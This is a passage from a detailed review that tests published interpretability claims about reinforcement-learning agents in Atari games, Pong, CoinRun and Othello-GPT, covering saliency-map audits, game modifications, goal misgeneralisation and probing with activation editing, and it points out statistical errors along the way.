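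That conclusion is right, but the experiment did support half of the hypothesis. The saliency map marked the score display as important, and the agent played worse when the researchers tampered with the display, so the score does affect the agent's play. It isn't surprising that the saliency stayed the same. A driver may look at a broken speedometer as often as before and still drive too fast. The second half of the hypothesis, that the agent uses the score to guide its route, remains open.

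Atrey and colleagues also checked whether the saliency changed more when the reward changed more. For object maps, the correlations were between 0.041 and 0.274. In the text they describe the p-values as insignificant for all but one of the four changes. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relation.) Their table shows the opposite:

| Change to the score | Correlation, object maps | p-value |
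|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | 0.274 | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random | 0.142 | 0.000007 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Decremented | 0.119 | 0.00015 |

Three of the four p-values are below 0.001, and only the fixed score gives an insignificant result. Across all three kinds of map, eight of the 11 p-values in the table are below 0.01. Perhaps someone wrote "insignificant" instead of "significant".

The mistake matters less than one might expect, because the correlations are weak whatever their p-values. Even the strongest one for object maps accounts for less than 8% of the variation (0.274² = 0.075). The p-values are also too small, because they were calculated as if 1,000 consecutive time steps were independent, when each is nearly the same as the one before. Part of the correlation may also be an artefact. When an agent died early, the researchers froze its reward and set its saliency to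 zero for the remaining steps, so both departed from their normal in-game values at the same moment.

### The Amidar enemies

In the saliency maps, enemies seemed to light up as they came near the player. Atrey and colleagues therefore hypothesized, as their third claim to test, that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. They recorded 1,000 frames of a game and measured, in each frame, the saliency of each of the five enemies and its distance from the player in horizontal plus vertical steps. Then they moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured again. If the hypothesis is right, saliency should fall as distance grows, giving negative correlations.

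| Enemy | Object map: observed | Object map: moved | Blur map: observed | Blur map: moved | Jacobian: observed | Jacobian: moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 | −0.055 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 | −0.145 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 | −0.113 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 | −0.087 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 | −0.076 | 0 |

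Atrey and colleagues write that there is clearly no correlation between saliency and distance in the object maps, and none in the other two kinds either. For object maps this is nearly true. Enemy 4 is a real exception, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸. Enemy 2 looks like another, but its correlation of −0.298 is probably a misprint. The p-value next to it is 0.35, and the two don't fit together. The usual test statistic for a correlation r over n frames is

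t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With r = −0.298 and n = 1,000, the t-statistic is about −9.9 and the p-value would be near zero. With r = −0.0298, the t-statistic is −0.94 and the p-value is 0.35. The first correlation is therefore most likely missing a zero after the decimal point.

The statement is wrong for blur maps. All five correlations are negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and all five p-values are below one in a hundred million. The relation is weak, since distance accounts for only 4 to 10% of the variation, but it gives some support to the researchers' first impression that nearby enemies are brighter.

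Moving the enemies is the more important test, because a correlation in ordinary play can have other causes. An enemy might be salient in a certain corridor for reasons unrelated to distance, and the player might often be near that corridor. When the enemies were moved, the correlations look like zero for most of them. But the p-values imply only about 110 to 160 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5. With 130 measurements, a true correlation of −0.2 would fail to reach significance more than a third of the time. Enemy 1 was salient more often, so it had a larger sample, and in the blur maps it showed a small effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.01). One such result among five could be luck, or it could mean that the other samples were too small.

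For the Jacobian maps, the table gives a slope, correlation and p-value of 0 for every enemy. These can't be valid results, because a correlation of exactly zero has a p-value of 1. The calculation probably failed, perhaps because the saliency was the same in every altered frame, but Atrey and colleagues took the zeros as a sign that distance has no effect. The blur results also suggest haste. For moved enemies 4 and 5, the slope and correlation have opposite signs, though in a simple regression they must have the same sign.

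Based on the numerical results, the claim that nearby enemies are more salient failed for object maps, though the result for enemy 4 is unresolved. The claim is undecided for blur maps and has not had a usable test for Jacobian maps.

None of this measures whether the agent avoids enemies. Tosch and colleagues had tested that directly, also with an A2C agent. It had trained on a version of Amidar in which the enemies follow fixed loops. The researchers replaced these with enemies that start close to the player and either wander at random or chase the player. The agent did surprisingly well at first, but only because it immediately used up its jumps, which carry the player past an enemy. Without the jump button it died quickly. Tosch and colleagues concluded that such agents may have memorised the enemies' paths more than they have learned to avoid them. This seems plausible, although a group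 of enemies starting that close might kill any player who can't jump, and the researchers did not report how a person would do.

### How far the experiments reach

The survey lists no claims about Amidar, so two of the three hypotheses have no counterpart in it. The third has only a poor match. The survey lists Greydanus and colleagues' "tunneling mode" as a description without an explanation. The closest explanation is Nikulin and colleagues' suggestion that one of their agents sees shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. Their guess that the other agent just aims where it has hit before fits the result with the shifted wall rather well.

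The agents were different too. Atrey and colleagues note that their method would not work well for repeated changes to an agent with a memory layer, such as the agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied. The paper shows how to turn a remark about a saliency map into a claim that can fail a test, and how easily people see patterns that measurement does not support. But it adds no tests of the published claims to the three experiments in the survey. The other 43 claims remained untested, which matters for the calculation in "What failure rate the record supports".

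Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between game concepts and behaviour, which goes a little further than this evidence. In their conference abstract, they describe the maps more mildly as "best viewed as an exploratory tool". The experiments support the milder version, since in Amidar the map of the score display led the researchers to something that did affect the agent's play.

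### What later papers made of it

Some later papers describe the audit accurately. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) cites it to support the claim that saliency does not necessarily correspond to what an agent represents internally, which is roughly what the tunnel experiment showed.

Others state the result more strongly. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that "only 7% of interpretability claims were experimentally verified". The figure is correct, but it refers to 46 claims about saliency maps from 11 papers, nearly all on Atari games, rather than to interpretability in general. Only three of the 46 claims were tested, and all three passed. A reader could easily take the sentence to mean that the other 93% were tested and failed.

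Maier and colleagues go further in their 2026 paper on the rebuilt Atari console, writing that the audit showed that popular explanations of Atari agents are "frequently unfalsifiable and do not hold up". Atrey and colleagues wrote something close to the first claim, but they tested whether explanations hold up only for hypotheses of their own. The two claims are also hard to reconcile, since an explanation that no observation could contradict can't have failed a test.

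*Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) cites the audit only for the observation that researchers often use saliency maps to explain agents, and does not follow its advice to test explanations by changing the game. Instead, it looks for places where blur maps overlap with the agent's attention maps, but an explanation can be wrong even when the two maps agree. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* came out in December 2020, some months after the conference, and does not cite the audit, although it cites Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks.

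Beylier and colleagues overstate what the 7% figure shows, but they make a serious attempt to answer the criticism. They add up the saliency on each object over a fixed set of 50 screens, rather than picking out a few striking frames, and follow these totals through training. They compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat their main results with other kinds of map, and check whether differences in the maps match differences in behaviour. In Breakout, for example, they change the colour of the bricks or the score display and see how well the agent plays. They accept that a map alone cannot establish that the agent uses what the map highlights.

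Nobody appears to have repeated the three case studies, on the same agents or others, and none of the groups behind the 46 claims seems to have published a reply. The closest thing to a follow-up is a benchmark by Huber and colleagues from the following year. It tested the saliency maps of DQN agents rather than the explanations based on such maps, and Breakout was the only game it shared with the audit.

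## Tests that change the game, 2019 to 2026

In their Breakout test, Atrey and colleagues changed the game and examined the effect on the saliency map. Other researchers have changed a game, with Pong the best-known case, and recorded how well the agent still played, which tests a claim about strategy more directly.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained agents to play Pong from the screen image. The agents' saliency maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Someone looking at the maps would probably conclude that the agent watches the ball, moves to meet it, and tries to send it past the opponent.

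The researchers came to doubt this because of a second kind of agent they had designed so that people could read its decisions. A program first lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them. Finally, a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these numbers, picks the action. In the researchers' Pong example, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

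This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with only a small delay. The researchers had an agent play randomly for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation between them was 99.6%, or 99.5% when calculated from ranks. An agent can therefore estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The paddle may be more reliable than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen.

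To test whether agents use this shortcut, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing as usual. Both kinds of agent had played well in normal Pong but now fell to the level of random play. DQN agents failed in much the same way. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the decision-tree agents, the new agents could play both versions, so the altered game was still playable.

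The researchers also used a "lazy enemy" version, in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, until the agent hits it back. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) explains how to make it. The software overwrites the console's memory while the game runs. Two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but only one can be used to move it, because at the next step the game replaces any value written to the other. While the ball travels towards the agent, the software keeps returning the opponent to the height where it last touched the ball.

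*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reports how six learning methods scored on this version. A Pong game ends when one side reaches 21 points. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so −15 means the agent lost 21 to 6.

| Method | Normal Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN, a later version of DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN, a later version of DQN | 19 | −18 |
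| C51, a later version of DQN | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

IMPALA, an actor-critic method designed for training on many machines at once, is an exception. Its agents were mediocre at normal Pong but kept most of their score when the opponent stood still. The paper suggests that IMPALA's way of training may explain its general robustness, but its network also differs from the standard one. The comparison with PPO doesn't settle which of these matters, because PPO used the standard network according to the main text but an IMPALA-style network according to the appendix.

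### Why the agents failed

The result with the invisible opponent has two possible explanations. The agents may have been using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. In that case, the saliency maps correctly highlighted the opponent, and the mistake was to infer from them that the agents were playing sensibly. Alternatively, the agents may have failed because they had never seen a screen without an opponent. Networks can fail on unfamiliar images for reasons largely unrelated to strategy. In Boxing, for example, turning the player's figure red lowered PPO's score from 99 to −1.

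The lazy enemy version makes the second explanation less likely, since all the objects are present and look the same. Only the relation between the ball and the opponent's paddle is different. The game isn't harder either, since PPO agents trained on this version from the start scored 18.1 on it, compared with 16.0 for agents that trained and played on the normal version.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021) provides some earlier evidence from a different version of Pong, which the researchers wrote so that they could control how the opponent moved. One opponent always followed the ball, like the one in the Atari game. Another followed the ball only when it was coming closer, and otherwise moved up or down at random. Agents trained against the first opponent often beat it, but they did no better than random moves against the second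 opponent or a person, even though the opponent was visible and moving.

Neuwirth and Riley suggested that these agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position, three years before Delfosse and colleagues described the problem as previously unknown. Neuwirth and Riley also found that an agent trained with a much larger ball could compete with a person. This fits the idea that agents rely on the paddle when the ball is hard to see, but they describe the evidence only briefly and give no scores for the games against a new opponent.

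Recording where the agent moves its own paddle would be a more decisive test. If the agent gets the ball's height from the opponent's position, its paddle should end up near the lazy enemy's height, which should not happen if the change simply disrupts its play. None of these papers reports this measurement.

The agents kept some of their skill against the lazy enemy. In the *HackAtari* experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents scored −12.6 against it, compared with −20.1 for random play and −12.2 for the few people tested. The agents could still be making some use of the ball itself, or of the opponent's paddle, which stays at the height from which the ball set off.

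On balance, the claim that these agents play Pong by following the ball failed. The researchers tested the same agents whose maps they had drawn, which is unusual in this field. The more specific claim, that agents use the opponent's paddle to find the ball, held for the decision-tree agent, whose rule can be read directly. It is the best explanation so far for agents that play from pixels, but IMPALA limits how far it generalizes to deep agents.

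Delfosse and colleagues write that their results call into question how faithful such maps are. This seems too harsh, because the map marked the opponent as important and the agent could not play without seeing it. The map could not show how the agent used the opponent. The researchers themselves put into words the "sensible play" interpretation that they then refuted, so this was not a failure of someone else's published explanation.

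### Earlier explanations of Pong agents

Delfosse and colleagues cite one earlier paper as agreeing with their maps, *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* by Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019). But Weitkamp and colleagues reached a different conclusion about their strongest agent, which was trained for at least 40 million frames and won all 100 of its test games by 21 to 0. After the opening round, it scored every point with the same shot, then retreated to the lower right corner. They concluded that it was mostly not reacting to the ball and was waiting to repeat a shot that worked. Another agent, trained for only 500,000 frames, did follow the ball and averaged a score of about 15.

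This is close to the 2018 claim that a Pong agent had overfit to its opponent. The newer tests partly support that claim, because agents that easily beat the usual opponent can lose badly when it behaves differently. However, Greydanus and colleagues thought their agent had learned a precise series of moves, which is a different mechanism from using the opponent's paddle to find the ball. If the opponent were invisible but played exactly as before, an agent that had memorised a series of moves should keep winning, while an agent that relied on seeing the opponent's paddle should fail.

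The 2018 map also gives no sign of the paddle shortcut, because it highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. The newer agents played in a version of the software that randomly repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, which makes it hard to win with a memorised series of moves. They may therefore have learned something different from the 2018 agent. The general claim that Pong agents can overfit to their opponent has held for most of the agents tested. The claim about the 2018 agent has gained some support, but nobody seems to have tested that agent, or its supposed series of moves, against a changed opponent.

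### Changing many games at once

*HackAtari* started with 50 variations of 16 games and has since grown to more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tested the six learning methods on 32 of these variations, covering 17 games (C51 was available for only 12). Most of the changes were meant to be *simplifications*, changes that would not make people play worse, so that if an agent did worse, added difficulty could not be the reason.

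To check that the changes were simplifications, the researchers recruited about 130 people online and gave each one of 15 games. People practised the normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the games. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version has police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze was different.

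Most agents did worse on most variations, often much worse. But the details vary a lot:

| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Space Invaders: shields move by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
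| Breakout: all bricks turn red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stand still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Someone might explain a DQN agent's high score by saying that it waits for a gap in the traffic. If so, it should cross easily when the traffic stops, but the DQN agents scored 0 in that test. Many explanations of Atari agents use words for human skills, such as aiming, avoiding and planning, which imply that the agent will cope with new situations that a person with the same skill could handle. The results are a good reason to doubt such an explanation until someone has tested it on the agent in question.

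The paper concludes that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, whatever the learning method. The scores do not fully support this, since they do not show how the agents were playing. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, PPO did badly in one arrangement and better than normal in the other, while IMPALA did the reverse. When the enemies in Star Gunner stood still, two of the three methods in the table scored far higher. Because the results vary this much, an explanation that holds for one agent may easily fail for another that plays the same game equally well.

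Some of the drops are also weak evidence of a shortcut. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. Without the monkeys, these agents can't do what they learned to do. In the *HackAtari* paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on this version from the start, and those agents also scored 0. The same happened in Donkey Kong without barrels. A score of 0 therefore reflects how hard the distant reward is to find by trial and error, and is little evidence of how the original agent sees the game.

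The comparison with people is also flawed. People had 15 minutes to get used to the altered game, and they always played it last, after practising the normal one. The agents' weights stayed fixed, so they could not learn during the test. The claim that the agents had already learned a general skill still fails, but part of the gap between people and agents exists because only the people could keep learning.

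Except for Pong, the paper tested agents' scores rather than published explanations. The Space Invaders result comes close to testing one. Greydanus and colleagues said their 2018 agent picked out individual aliens, and an agent that does so should not need the shields to be in exactly the usual place. Moving the shields by three pixels lowered DQN's score by almost 90%, but PPO's by less than 20%. The 2018 agent used a different learning method from either, so the claim about it remains untested.

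### Saliency profiles and behaviour

Beylier and colleagues connected saliency maps to behaviour more closely, using each object's share of the total saliency. They call these shares "attention" and their curves over training "attention trajectories", although their agents have no attention layer.

For Breakout, Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four learning methods. In all the agents, saliency first shifted from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores improved noticeably. The bricks' share of saliency later rose again to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. Agents trained with QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached final scores of about 400, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

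If these shares reflect what the agents depend on, then changing the bricks should hurt DQN and QR-DQN more than the others. The researchers changed the bricks' colour and measured

Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) / r_normal

where r is the average score over ten games. An agent that normally scores 400 and scores 20 with the new colour has a Δr of (20 − 400) / 400 = −0.95. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr came close to −1, which means an almost complete failure. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, and this had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

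The prediction therefore held. This is one of the better tests in the field because the researchers tested the same agents they had mapped, used a control, and got the same difference in saliency with three other kinds of map. But it shows only that some agents depend on the bricks more than others do, not what they use the bricks for.

The finding also does not yet support a general rule that DQN agents depend on the colour of the bricks. In the *HackAtari* tests, turning all the bricks red left DQN's Breakout score about the same, at 144 instead of 123. M-DQN's score also hardly changed, while i-DQN's fell from 259 to 103. The choice of colour might explain the disagreement. Atari agents usually see the screen in grey, so a new colour matters only if it is noticeably lighter or darker than the old one. Alternatively, the agents may have learned different things.

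Beylier and colleagues also wrote their own versions of Pong, two of which had a second ball. In one, the second ball had no effect on the reward, and in the other, the agent was rewarded for bouncing it off its paddle. The researchers then gave trained agents 100 trials in which the agents could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this.

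This result also supports the maps, but less strongly than it might seem, because the reward could explain both the saliency and the choice of ball. Anyone who knew the reward could have predicted the choice without a map. The most informative agents got no reward for the second ball. The maps still gave that ball some saliency, and the agents still went for it some of the time, which the reward alone would not have predicted.

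A third experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press one of four coloured buttons. The agents relied more on sensing the arm's position than on vision, and the researchers suspected that they had memorised where the buttons were. They trained new agents with buttons that moved. These agents paid more attention to the buttons but hardly learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the original agents. The claim about memorised positions remains untested, because the researchers did not move the buttons for the original agents to see whether they reached for the old positions.

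### Pinball and Amidar

Beylier and colleagues built on *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which had measured how a DQN agent's saliency on objects in Breakout changed during training. The 2019 study also has a well-known explanation of an agent that played Atari's Video Pinball. People play pinball mainly with the flippers, the two levers that keep the ball in play. This agent instead got the ball close to a high-scoring switch, then repeatedly nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch. A real pinball machine shuts off play, or "tilts", if the player shakes it too much, but the agent had learned to nudge the table without setting off the tilt in the Atari version.

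This explanation held. It describes behavior that anyone can count in a recording of the game, such as how often the agent nudges the table and how often the ball crosses the switch. It therefore needs less evidence than a claim about what an agent represents or intends. A test could still make the table tilt after fewer nudges and check whether the agent adjusts its nudging or carries on and loses the ball. The result would show whether it responds to the danger of a tilt or has only learned a rhythm that happens to be safe.

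Before the audit of saliency claims, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used Amidar to test the broader idea that agents that play well have learned a general understanding of the game. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they put trained agents into situations slightly different from the ones the agents reached in their own play, for example by removing an enemy. The agents often made poor decisions, even though the researchers had not picked these situations to be especially difficult.

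The claim that such agents have learned a general representation of Amidar therefore failed in its strong form, while the claim that their skill depends on familiar situations held. This fits the results Tosch and colleagues later got with new enemies in the same game. The claim that held describes a weakness, as do the three tested claims in the audit's survey. The pinball claim is a partial exception, because it describes a successful strategy, though not one the game's designers would have wanted.

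### The coin in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can train on many of them and can't succeed by memorising one. But in training the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that heads for the coin behaves the same way as one that heads for the end of the level.

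In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain what a CoinRun agent sees. They broke down one layer's activations into a small number of *features*, patterns of activation that tend to occur together. They labelled each feature by the parts of the game that activated it, such as buzzsaws, enemies and the coin. They then used feature attribution to calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the network's estimate of the state value.

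The researchers tested some of these labels by changing the network instead of the game. If the network uses a feature to detect buzzsaws, removing that feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws but leave its other abilities mostly intact. They edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the feature. The edited agent failed at buzzsaws much more often, without a similar rise in other kinds of failure. A similar edit worked for enemies moving left. The edited agents still avoided many of the obstacles, so the network probably had other ways of detecting them.

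The claims about obstacles and enemies therefore held when tested on the same network that the researchers had explained. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map and a video. It supports a claim about what the network detects and how that affects its play, and that claim implied a specific prediction that could have been false.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested what CoinRun agents are trying to reach. They trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of each level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The failure became much rarer when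 even a small percentage of the training levels had the coin somewhere else.

The experiment showed that the agents often ignored the coin, so the claim that such agents have learned to go for it failed. Delfosse and colleagues write that the agents "avoid the coin". That would be a different claim, since an agent that avoids the coin should go out of its way to miss it, rather than pick it up whenever it is on the route, as an agent that ignores it should.

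This result does not contradict the explanations by Hilton and colleagues. A network can detect coins and raise its estimate of the state value when it sees one, but still choose moves to reach the end of the level. In ordinary levels the coin and the end appear together, so attribution on those levels can't show which the agent is pursuing. *HackAtari* uses CoinRun and Pong to argue that maps are not enough to detect such problems and that researchers need to vary the game. This seems right for claims about goals.

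Nobody appears to have run both kinds of test on the same network. Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents, and there seems to be no published test of Hilton and colleagues' agent with the coin moved, so whether that agent was going for the coin is untested. A useful experiment would move the coin for an agent whose coin feature researchers have already identified, and then remove the feature as well. If the agent runs past the coin but the feature still responds to it, the label is right and the agent has a different goal. If the feature responds to the end of the level even when the coin is somewhere else, the label is wrong.

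## Claims about the inner workings of board-game and puzzle networks, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have studied networks that play Othello, chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, and have tested their explanations by editing the network, as Hilton and colleagues did with their CoinRun agent. They have tested these mechanistic claims, or claims about what a network computes internally, much more than claims based on saliency maps. They usually ran an experiment before publishing, and in Othello and chess other groups have since tested the same trained network.

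### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations. To build one for Othello, researchers run the network on many games and, after each move, save its activations and record whether a certain square is empty, black or white. They train the probe to predict the state of the square from the activations, then test it on new games. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to score each possible state. A *non-linear* probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

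An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it, and a powerful probe may work out part of the answer itself. To find out what the network uses, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this by activation patching. In one of their chess puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The method has four steps:

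1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability it gives to the winning move.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" copy of the puzzle, in which a small change, such as an extra or missing piece, makes the network prefer a different move.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but at one layer replace the activations for one square with those from the corrupted run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the probability of the winning move has fallen.

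Jenner and colleagues measured the fall in log-odds, which for a probability p are

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Across all the puzzles, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average. If the network gave that move a probability of 50% before patching, a fall of this size would multiply the odds of 1 by e^−1.88, giving 0.153, which is a probability of 0.153 / 1.153, or about 13%. If the probability had been 99%, the same fall would have lowered it only to 94%. Log-odds therefore make it easier to compare puzzles on which the network's certainty differed.

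### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A list of the moves so far shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colour of each disc requires tracking all the flips.

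In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a network with the same design as a small language model, to continue such lists with a legal move. It isn't an agent in the strict sense, because it receives no reward and isn't trained to win. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor any information about a board, and represented each move as one of 60 symbols. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

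Li and colleagues then used probes to look for a representation of the board. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% they got wrong on a network with random weights. The error rate of non-linear probes fell to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed at about 25% on the random one. The researchers concluded that the trained network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

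They also tested whether the network uses this representation. They chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different state for it, and let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the representation, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The researchers counted the moves it wrongly included or left out. Measured against the legal moves on the edited board, its predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked equally well on boards that can't occur in a real game, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, because the researchers used the probe to make the edit but judged the result by the network's own predictions.

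Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the same trained network. (Wattenberg also worked on the original paper.) They used linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it was black or white. Accuracy reached up to 99.6%, compared with about 75% for black and white.

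The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Suppose the network stores +1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "theirs", and +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black if the two numbers have the same sign. To find its colour, a probe has to multiply them, which a linear probe cannot do because it can only add. A non-linear probe can approximate multiplication, which would explain why it succeeded for Li and colleagues.

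The new labels also made the network easier to control. Each linear probe gives a direction in the space of activations, and Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own. These edits left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the more complicated edits by Li and colleagues. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02.

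One weakness of the probe results is their low baseline. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of about 35% for a network with random weights, but according to Li and colleagues, a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) set a much stronger baseline for the same network by training classifiers on a summary of the moves that included who placed a disc on the square and how long ago, but nothing about flips. These classifiers were right about 80% of the time on the black and white labels. Garg's linear probe scored 74% on the same labels, so its score is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips.

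For "mine" and "theirs", the same kind of summary gave an accuracy of 81%, and the linear probe scored 98.6%. Garg measures how much of the possible improvement a probe achieves:

(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

The result is 92% for the linear probe with the new labels and 45% for a non-linear probe with the old ones. Garg notes that a baseline with some rough rules for flips would score higher, which would lower these percentages. But Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the earlier researchers did, and this probably made the probes less accurate.

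The claim that Othello-GPT has and uses an internal board state passed tests on the original network with two kinds of edit and a demanding baseline. Results from similar networks also support it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a single-layer version, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found supporting evidence in seven kinds of language model trained on Othello.

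The claim that the representation is non-linear failed. The original measurement was correct, and Garg's linear probes for black and white did just as badly. But the original researchers had tried only one way of labelling the discs, and they wrongly concluded that no simple linear code existed.

### Many small rules

A network could work out the board with a general procedure for flipping discs, or with many rules that each cover a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which other researchers had found in a single neuron. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

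Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the board state and the latest move, using at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced the activations of the well-predicted neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its performance fell sharply.

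The researchers also tested individual rules. A move to a certain square can be legal because of a line of discs along a diagonal or because of one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of these patterns and measured how much the probability of the move fell. It fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 when another one did. In their abstract, they describe the effect as about 5 to 10 times stronger, but that figure compares how often the probability fell almost to zero, and it excludes the squares near the centre, where the method worked less well.

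The claim that Othello-GPT uses many local rules therefore held for a large share of the neurons in one layer, but it is too broad as an account of the whole network. More than half the neurons in that layer do not fit a short rule well, and Singh and colleagues cite other work that found disc-flipping circuits that are not rule-based in this sense.

Local rules are compatible with the claim about the board, since the network could use them to work out the board and then use the board to find legal moves. But it doesn't always seem to work in that order. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the whole board was first correct with the layer where the legal moves were. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often towards the end. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left and most of them are legal moves. But editing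 the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, leaving only 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses both methods at once.

### Whether the board amounts to a world model

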